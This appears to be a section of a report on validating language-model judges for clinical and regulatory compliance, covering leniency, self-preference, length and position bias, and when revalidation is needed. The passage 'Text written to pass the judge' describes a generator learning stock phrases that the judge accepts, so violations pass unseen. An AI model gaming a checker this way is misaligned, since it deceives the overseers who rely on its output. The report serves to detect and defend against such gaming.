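For the natural violations, a validation also has to state who the annotators were and how well they agreed on each rule. Li, Akhtar and colleagues recommend reporting agreement between experts before agreement between the judge and the experts. The CHEERS study shows why, since disagreements between its reviewers alone move the share of correct flags from 49% to 87%. When annotators can't agree on what violates a rule, low recall may be due more to the rule's wording than to the judge.

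## Whether agreement survives bias and changed conditions

A validation tests one judge, with one prompt, on one batch of text. Its results may no longer hold if any of these changes. They can also be misleading from the start if the judge errs mostly in one direction, because checking more texts doesn't cancel out such errors.

### Leniency

A lenient judge passes text that annotators would fail. Li and colleagues suggest that language models may imitate what grading looks like, using cues such as fluency, rather than apply criteria as fixed rules. They cite a model examiner in medical education that marked leniently until its prompt included an instruction to be strict. Researchers can detect leniency by comparing the judge's grades with the annotators' on the same texts and checking whether the judge passes text the annotators fail more often than the reverse.

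Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026), in *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, tested whether chatbots go along with patients' mistaken beliefs. Their 1,272 conversations covered 14 models and 30 treatments, from mastectomy to colloidal silver. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, scored each conversation on six criteria and rated it "Strong", "Moderate" or "Weak", with "Weak" counted as unsafe. The share of unsafe conversations was 5.1% when the user's framing fitted the evidence and 14.4% when it did not.

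To validate the judge, two medically trained annotators labelled 88 pilot conversations, with adjudication where they disagreed. The judge rated 61 of the 88 as Strong, against 42 after adjudication, and it matched the adjudicated rating in 64 cases. These totals imply that it rated 19 to 21 of the 46 weaker conversations as Strong, but at most two of the 42 Strong ones as weaker. It therefore rated only 54% to 59% of the weaker conversations below Strong. The paper's summary of the validation reports 86.2% agreement, which obscures this leniency because it counts a match with either annotator.

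One criterion was almost an explicit rule. When the user thanked the chatbot for recommending a treatment, the chatbot had to state that it had not recommended one. The annotators agreed on 78 of the 88 conversations, their highest agreement on any criterion, but the judge contradicted both annotators on 20 of those 78. This counts against the view that judges can replace annotators wherever a rule is explicit.

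Only two of the 88 conversations were Weak after adjudication, so the validation hardly tested the judge on the outcome that the study reports. Kouzy and colleagues infer from the judge's leniency that the true rates of unsafe responses are probably higher. That is plausible, but a judge can rate Moderate answers as Strong without missing dangerous ones. The comparison between the two framings is more reliable than the rates, provided the judge missed a similar share of unsafe conversations under both.

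Judges can also be too strict. The Mayo Clinic judge flagged more responses than the physicians did, while some models in *AIReg-Bench* tended to be lenient. Researchers therefore have to measure whether each judge is too strict or too lenient on each rule.

### Preference for a model's own text

A judge may favour text from its own model for two reasons. First, a model's own style is probably easy for it to predict, and earlier research found that judges rate easily predicted (low-perplexity) text higher than people do. Second, the judge and the generator may share gaps in knowledge, as Li and colleagues describe. If a generator omits a risk because it doesn't recognise the risk as serious, a judge from the same family may overlook the omission for the same reason. The second problem is worse in a compliance check because it hides violations.

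It is hard to test for this preference because a model may rank its own answers highly when they really are better. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, get around the difficulty by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer:

bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family answered 620 real questions from US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shown in random order without model names. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. Part of this gap arises because the other judges also ranked their own answers higher, which pushed the remaining answers down. If all the judges were equally biased, this effect would explain an eighth of the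 gap, and each judge would be raising its own answer by slightly more than one place.

No physician ranked the answers, so the experiment doesn't establish which judge ranked them most accurately. But eight judges can't all be right when each ranks its own answer higher than the others do. This self-preference persisted when the researchers removed the scoring criteria, and it was about half as large in simulated consultations, at 0.53 to 0.62 places. Narrow criteria may not eliminate it, since Ansari and colleagues cite research that found self-preference even with objective yes-or-no questions.

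A judge's preference for its own text can extend to text from related models. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models from their own families, although the small Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that function similarly to them. The judges in InformGen and the cancer study each assessed some text from models made by their own developer, so this bias could have affected their results.

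In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) checked for a similar bias towards AI output. Their agent, MIRA, questions simulated patients based on real hospital records, orders tests and proposes a diagnosis. A language model judged whether diagnoses from MIRA and from human physicians were correct. A board-certified physician then assessed 200 cases without knowing where each diagnosis came from, and agreed with the judge on 96.5%. For 37 patients, the physician assessed both a diagnosis from MIRA and one from a human. McNemar's test on these pairs found no sign that the judge favoured either source (P = 1.00).

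However, McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the judge was right about one diagnosis and wrong about the other. If n such pairs all lean the same way, the P value is

P = 2 × 0.5ⁿ

When every error favours the same side, five usable pairs give a p-value of 0.06 and six give 0.03, so the test needs at least six to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. If the judge errs on 3.5% of diagnoses, 37 patients will yield only two or three usable pairs, and the test would probably have found nothing even if every error had favoured MIRA. An 80% chance of detecting a bias in which three out of four errors favour the AI would require about 30 usable pairs, or more than 400 patients at this error rate.

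Ferber and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of disagreements limits the test. Their check of a second judge, which assessed whether prescriptions followed clinical guidelines, is somewhat more informative. The physician agreed with this judge on 94.5% of 256 assessments, leaving about 14 disagreements, and the judge's error rates did not differ between MIRA's prescriptions and the physicians'.

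### Preference for long and confident text

A longer text gives the judge more sentences that resemble what a rule requires. Li and colleagues report that judges can also mistake clear organisation for completeness and an assertive tone for professional credibility. In one experiment that Ansari and colleagues cite, some judges still gave long medical answers high scores after researchers paired the answers with unrelated questions.

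Both tendencies could lead a judge to rate the cancer trial's consent form too favorably. Suppose the Risks section discusses nausea for three paragraphs, then adds, "We have described all the important risks of this study," but omits liver damage. It would look more complete than a single sentence about nausea, even though both leave out the same risk. To test for the bias, researchers can add harmless padding to a section with a known violation, or make its tone more confident, and run the judge again. Any change from "violated" to "met" is an error, because the edit did not supply the missing statement.

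### An audit of three judging formats

The broadest medical test of these problems comes from a German university hospital. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) compared six open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Google and Mistral with clinical experts. The researchers chose models that a hospital can run on its own computers because European privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside companies.

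The audit covered three judging formats. For the last column of the table, the researchers replaced the experts with one of the judges that had agreed with them most closely in that format.

| Format | Text | Result of replacing the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a scale | Summaries of 105 clinical reports, and 97 nursing summaries | 57.2% of ratings changed |
| Choice between two texts | 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a person and one by a model | 41.7% of winners changed |
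| Pass or fail | 710 segments of letters that explain tumour-board results to patients | 10.2% of major or critical errors missed |

The researchers chose these judges using the same data used to test them, so the results are probably somewhat better than a hospital would get on new text. They also tested the formats on different texts, which may explain part of the difference in results between formats.

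Agreement was worst when the judge chose between two discharge summaries. Each judge compared every pair in both orders and reversed between 17% and 34% of its choices when the summaries swapped places. All the judges were less accurate when the human-written summary came second. For MedGemma, Google's medical model, accuracy fell from 54% to 30%.

Pakull and colleagues also conclude that the judges preferred machine-written text, because far more of the reversed votes moved towards the model's summary than towards the human one. A preference for whichever text comes first could produce the same pattern. If a judge chooses the human summary when it comes first and the model's summary after the swap, it has picked the first text both times. The overall vote is better evidence, since the experts preferred the human-written summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the selected judge did so in only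 66.3%. But random errors would also move the judge's figure closer to 50%, so the size of the preference remains uncertain.

The order in which texts are presented can't bias a judge that checks one text against one rule. Anyone who uses a judge to choose the better of two consent forms should run each pair in both orders and count it as a tie if the judge picks a different form the second time.

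The judges' scoring errors were far from random. On the clinical reports, the selected judge scored summaries higher than the experts did for succinctness on a net 96% of items and for accuracy on a net 64%. On the nursing summaries, it scored thoroughness lower than the experts did on a net 69%. The succinctness and thoroughness scores are consistent with a bias toward longer text. Inflated accuracy scores are more dangerous because they make a faulty summary look safe.

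Results in the pass-or-fail format, which most resembles a compliance check, depended heavily on the model. The share of serious errors caught ranged from 13% for one version of MedGemma to 90% for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which reached that figure partly by raising many false alarms.

The audit also tested four judge setups: the plain criteria, the criteria with the detailed rules used to train the human raters, the criteria with worked examples, and a majority vote of three models. The detailed rules made every model's scores less accurate. Pakull and colleagues suspect that the definitions clashed with the meanings the models had already learned for words such as "thorough". In the pass-or-fail task, though, the same kind of detail raised the share of errors caught by 8 to 10 percentage points for four models and lowered it by 10 points for MedGemma. Worked examples raised that share by 17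 points for one model and lowered it by 15 for another. No prompt improved a model's results in all three formats.

These results support giving a compliance judge the full rule, but only after testing the prompt with the model that will use it. A hospital can test sensitivity to wording by rephrasing the prompt several ways and counting how many verdicts change. It should then choose a final wording before validation, as the Mayo Clinic researchers did.

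### Altered text and old guidelines

Agreement on ordinary text may not hold for unusual text. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a decision aid for antidepressants. According to Li and colleagues, its judge, Claude Opus 4.6, had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators on unperturbed medical concepts, but only 0.24 on perturbed ones, which had been deliberately altered.

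Part of that steep fall could come from kappa's dependence on prevalence. A judge that gets 89% of each class right has a kappa of 0.78 when the two classes are equally common, but about 0.22 when one class makes up only 2% of the items. Recall on each class, reported for each set, would show whether the judge itself became less accurate.

Agreement also depends on the kind of judgement. *LLMs as Medical Safety Judges* (Diekmann, Fensore et al., 2025) compared LLM judges with human annotators on eight safety criteria and included adversarially altered questions. The judges were accurate on objective criteria, such as agreement with the scientific consensus, but less accurate on empathy and the extent of possible harm. Whether a consent form understates a risk is probably also one of these harder criteria.

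A study of real patients' questions had a similar split. Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, built ten chatbots for people with rheumatic diseases in Germany, each meant to answer from the current German guideline for one disease. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b judged all 6,291 answers, and two rheumatologists rated a random sample of 100.

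The judge agreed closely with the two rheumatologists on safety (AC2 of 0.91 and 0.96). It agreed much less on whether an answer followed the guideline, the criterion closest to a compliance check (AC2 of 0.38, 95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.53). Only one rheumatologist rated this criterion, so it is unclear whether two physicians would have agreed with each other any better.

The judge gave 95.3% of all answers the top safety rating, and such a lopsided mix of labels raises AC2 just as it raises AC1, so the safety result is less reassuring than it looks. The judge flagged 11 of the 6,291 answers as potentially unsafe, and both rheumatologists confirmed one of them. Wilhelmi and colleagues acknowledge that a random sample provides little evidence about rare, dangerous answers. They also used the rheumatologists' ratings of the 100 answers to refine the judge's prompts, then measured agreement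 on the same answers, so agreement on new answers could well be lower.

An answer could follow the written source and still be wrong. One chatbot told a user that no drug in the JAK inhibitor class had specific approval for ankylosing spondylitis, a disease of the spine. The guideline supported this, but regulators had since approved such drugs for the disease. A judge that checked the answer only against the guideline would have passed it.

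### Changes that require a new validation

The table lists the main changes that can make old figures unreliable, and the least that a hospital should do after each one.

| Change | Why agreement may fall | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New generator | It may break the rules in ways the judge misses | Label a sample of its text |
| Updated judge | The new model may read the same prompt differently | Run it on the texts already labelled |
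| Amended rule | Some of the old labels are now wrong | Relabel those texts for that rule, then run the judge |
| Another country's law | The requirements differ, and often the language | Write a new rule set and find annotators who know that law |
| Generator tuned to the judge | The remaining violations are the ones the judge misses | Label a sample of text the judge has passed |

A new generator can matter a great deal even when the subject stays the same, as in Fiedler's comparison of two small models.

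An updated judge takes the least work to test because the human labels remain valid, but it still needs testing because a newer or more elaborate model isn't always better at catching violations. In the German audit, the version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before it answers caught 62% of serious errors with the detailed rules, while the ordinary version caught 90%. The reasoning version was more precise overall, so a developer who looked only at false alarms would have considered it an improvement. Online providers can also replace their models, so a hospital should record the exact version behind each verdict and avoid model names that always point to the latest version.

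When a rule changes, researchers have to update the labels before they retest the judge. Otherwise, a judge that correctly applies the new rule will seem to have become worse. Rules can change soon after a judge is validated, as happened with the FDA's guidance on decision-support software.

When a judge is used in another country, its agreement with human annotators has to be checked almost from scratch, because the same statement can comply with one regulator's rules and break another's. The FDA and its European counterpart, for example, differ on follow-up after gene therapy. Language is a separate risk. Li and colleagues cite a study of answers about global health in which judges performed worse in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, than in English.

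### Text written to pass the judge

A judge can become less useful because people use it to improve the generator. Suppose a generator meets a rule in 70% of its drafts, and the judge has the recalls from the 1,000-check example: 60% for violations and 98% for compliant text. The hospital discards every draft that the judge flags and asks for a new one until a draft passes. The share of final drafts that meet the rule is then

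0.70 × 0.98 ÷ (0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.40) = 0.686 ÷ 0.806 = 85%

Using the judge has raised actual compliance from 70% to 85%. But the judge now passes every final draft, including the 15% that still violate the rules, so its violation recall on them is zero. The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't fix this, because with the earlier recalls it estimates the true compliance rate at 103%.

Training the generator on the verdicts could make this worse, since the generator might learn which phrases the judge accepts. It could routinely use a sentence such as "This study involves risks that may be serious" to pass the rule on foreseeable risks without naming any. The judge's violation recall would then fall even for first drafts.

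InformGen raises a milder version of this concern because its generator and judge use the same regulatory guidance. Giving the generator this guidance is reasonable, since consent forms have to follow it, but a high score may partly reflect that the draft repeats the wording the judge checks for.

Annotators who work from the same short rules as the model judge may accept the same stock phrases. A better test would be to give regulatory specialists the protocol and the regulation and ask them what a participant would not learn from the form. Developers should also keep a second judge with separately written rules and never use it to select or train the generator. If the first judge's scores rise and the second judge's don't, the generator has probably adapted to the first judge.

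### Which remedies work

Hiding from a judge which model wrote an answer doesn't remove self-preference. The judges in Ansari and colleagues' main experiment were not told which answers were theirs and still favoured them, so they evidently respond to something in the text. Revealing the names reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places. Blinding is more useful for the people who check the judge, as in the MIRA study, because it keeps their opinions of AI out of the reference labels.

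A judge from a different model family than the generator can't favour its own text and is less likely to overlook the same errors. The evidence for self-preference is strong, so using such a judge seems worthwhile whenever a suitable model is available. It won't remove a bias toward long or confident text, which models from different families may share. Neither *Play Favorites* nor Ansari and colleagues' experiment shows that switching families improves agreement with experts on regulatory rules.

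The evidence on panels of judges is mixed. Among the studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, panels had some of the highest agreement with experts, including 96% for a panel of four models from different companies. But those studies had well-defined tasks, which may explain the result. In the German audit, a majority vote of three models brought no measurable gain, and in Ghafouri's tests a vote of six worsened the detection of misreported values.

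Much depends on how the panel combines its verdicts. Suppose three judges each have a violation recall of 60% and flag 2% of compliant text, and their errors are independent:

| Flag the text if | Violations caught | Compliant text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One judge working alone flags it | 60% | 2% |
| At least two of three flag it | 65% | 0.1% |
| Any of the three flags it | 94% | 6% |

A majority vote mainly removes false alarms. In a consent form, a missed risk is usually worse than an unnecessary review, so it makes more sense to send the form to a person if any judge flags it. Because real judges share many errors, the gain would be smaller than in the table, and a violation that all three miss would still go undetected.

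Planted violations can reveal a bias that a random sample would miss. Researchers can delete the same risk from consent forms written by people and by several models, and from long and short versions of each. Because the violation is identical, any difference in the judge's recall must come from the surrounding text. Researchers can also plant as many violations as they need, which avoids the main weakness of the MIRA check. However, this method won't reveal kinds of violation that nobody thought to plant.

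A small set of planted violations can also serve as an alarm after each change. Suppose a validated judge catches 90% of violations, and the hospital runs 30 planted ones through every new version and investigates whenever the judge catches fewer than 24. A judge that still catches 90% will trigger a needless investigation about 3% of the time. A fall to 60% will almost always set off the alarm, but a fall to 80% will do so only about 39% of the time.

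Only fresh human labels can show how the judge performs on the text it now receives. Li and colleagues recommend regular revalidation, version records and monitoring for drift, but they cite no trial that measured how often to revalidate. Until someone runs one, it seems safer to relabel after each change than on a fixed schedule, because a single update can greatly reduce the accuracy of a judge that has been stable for a year.
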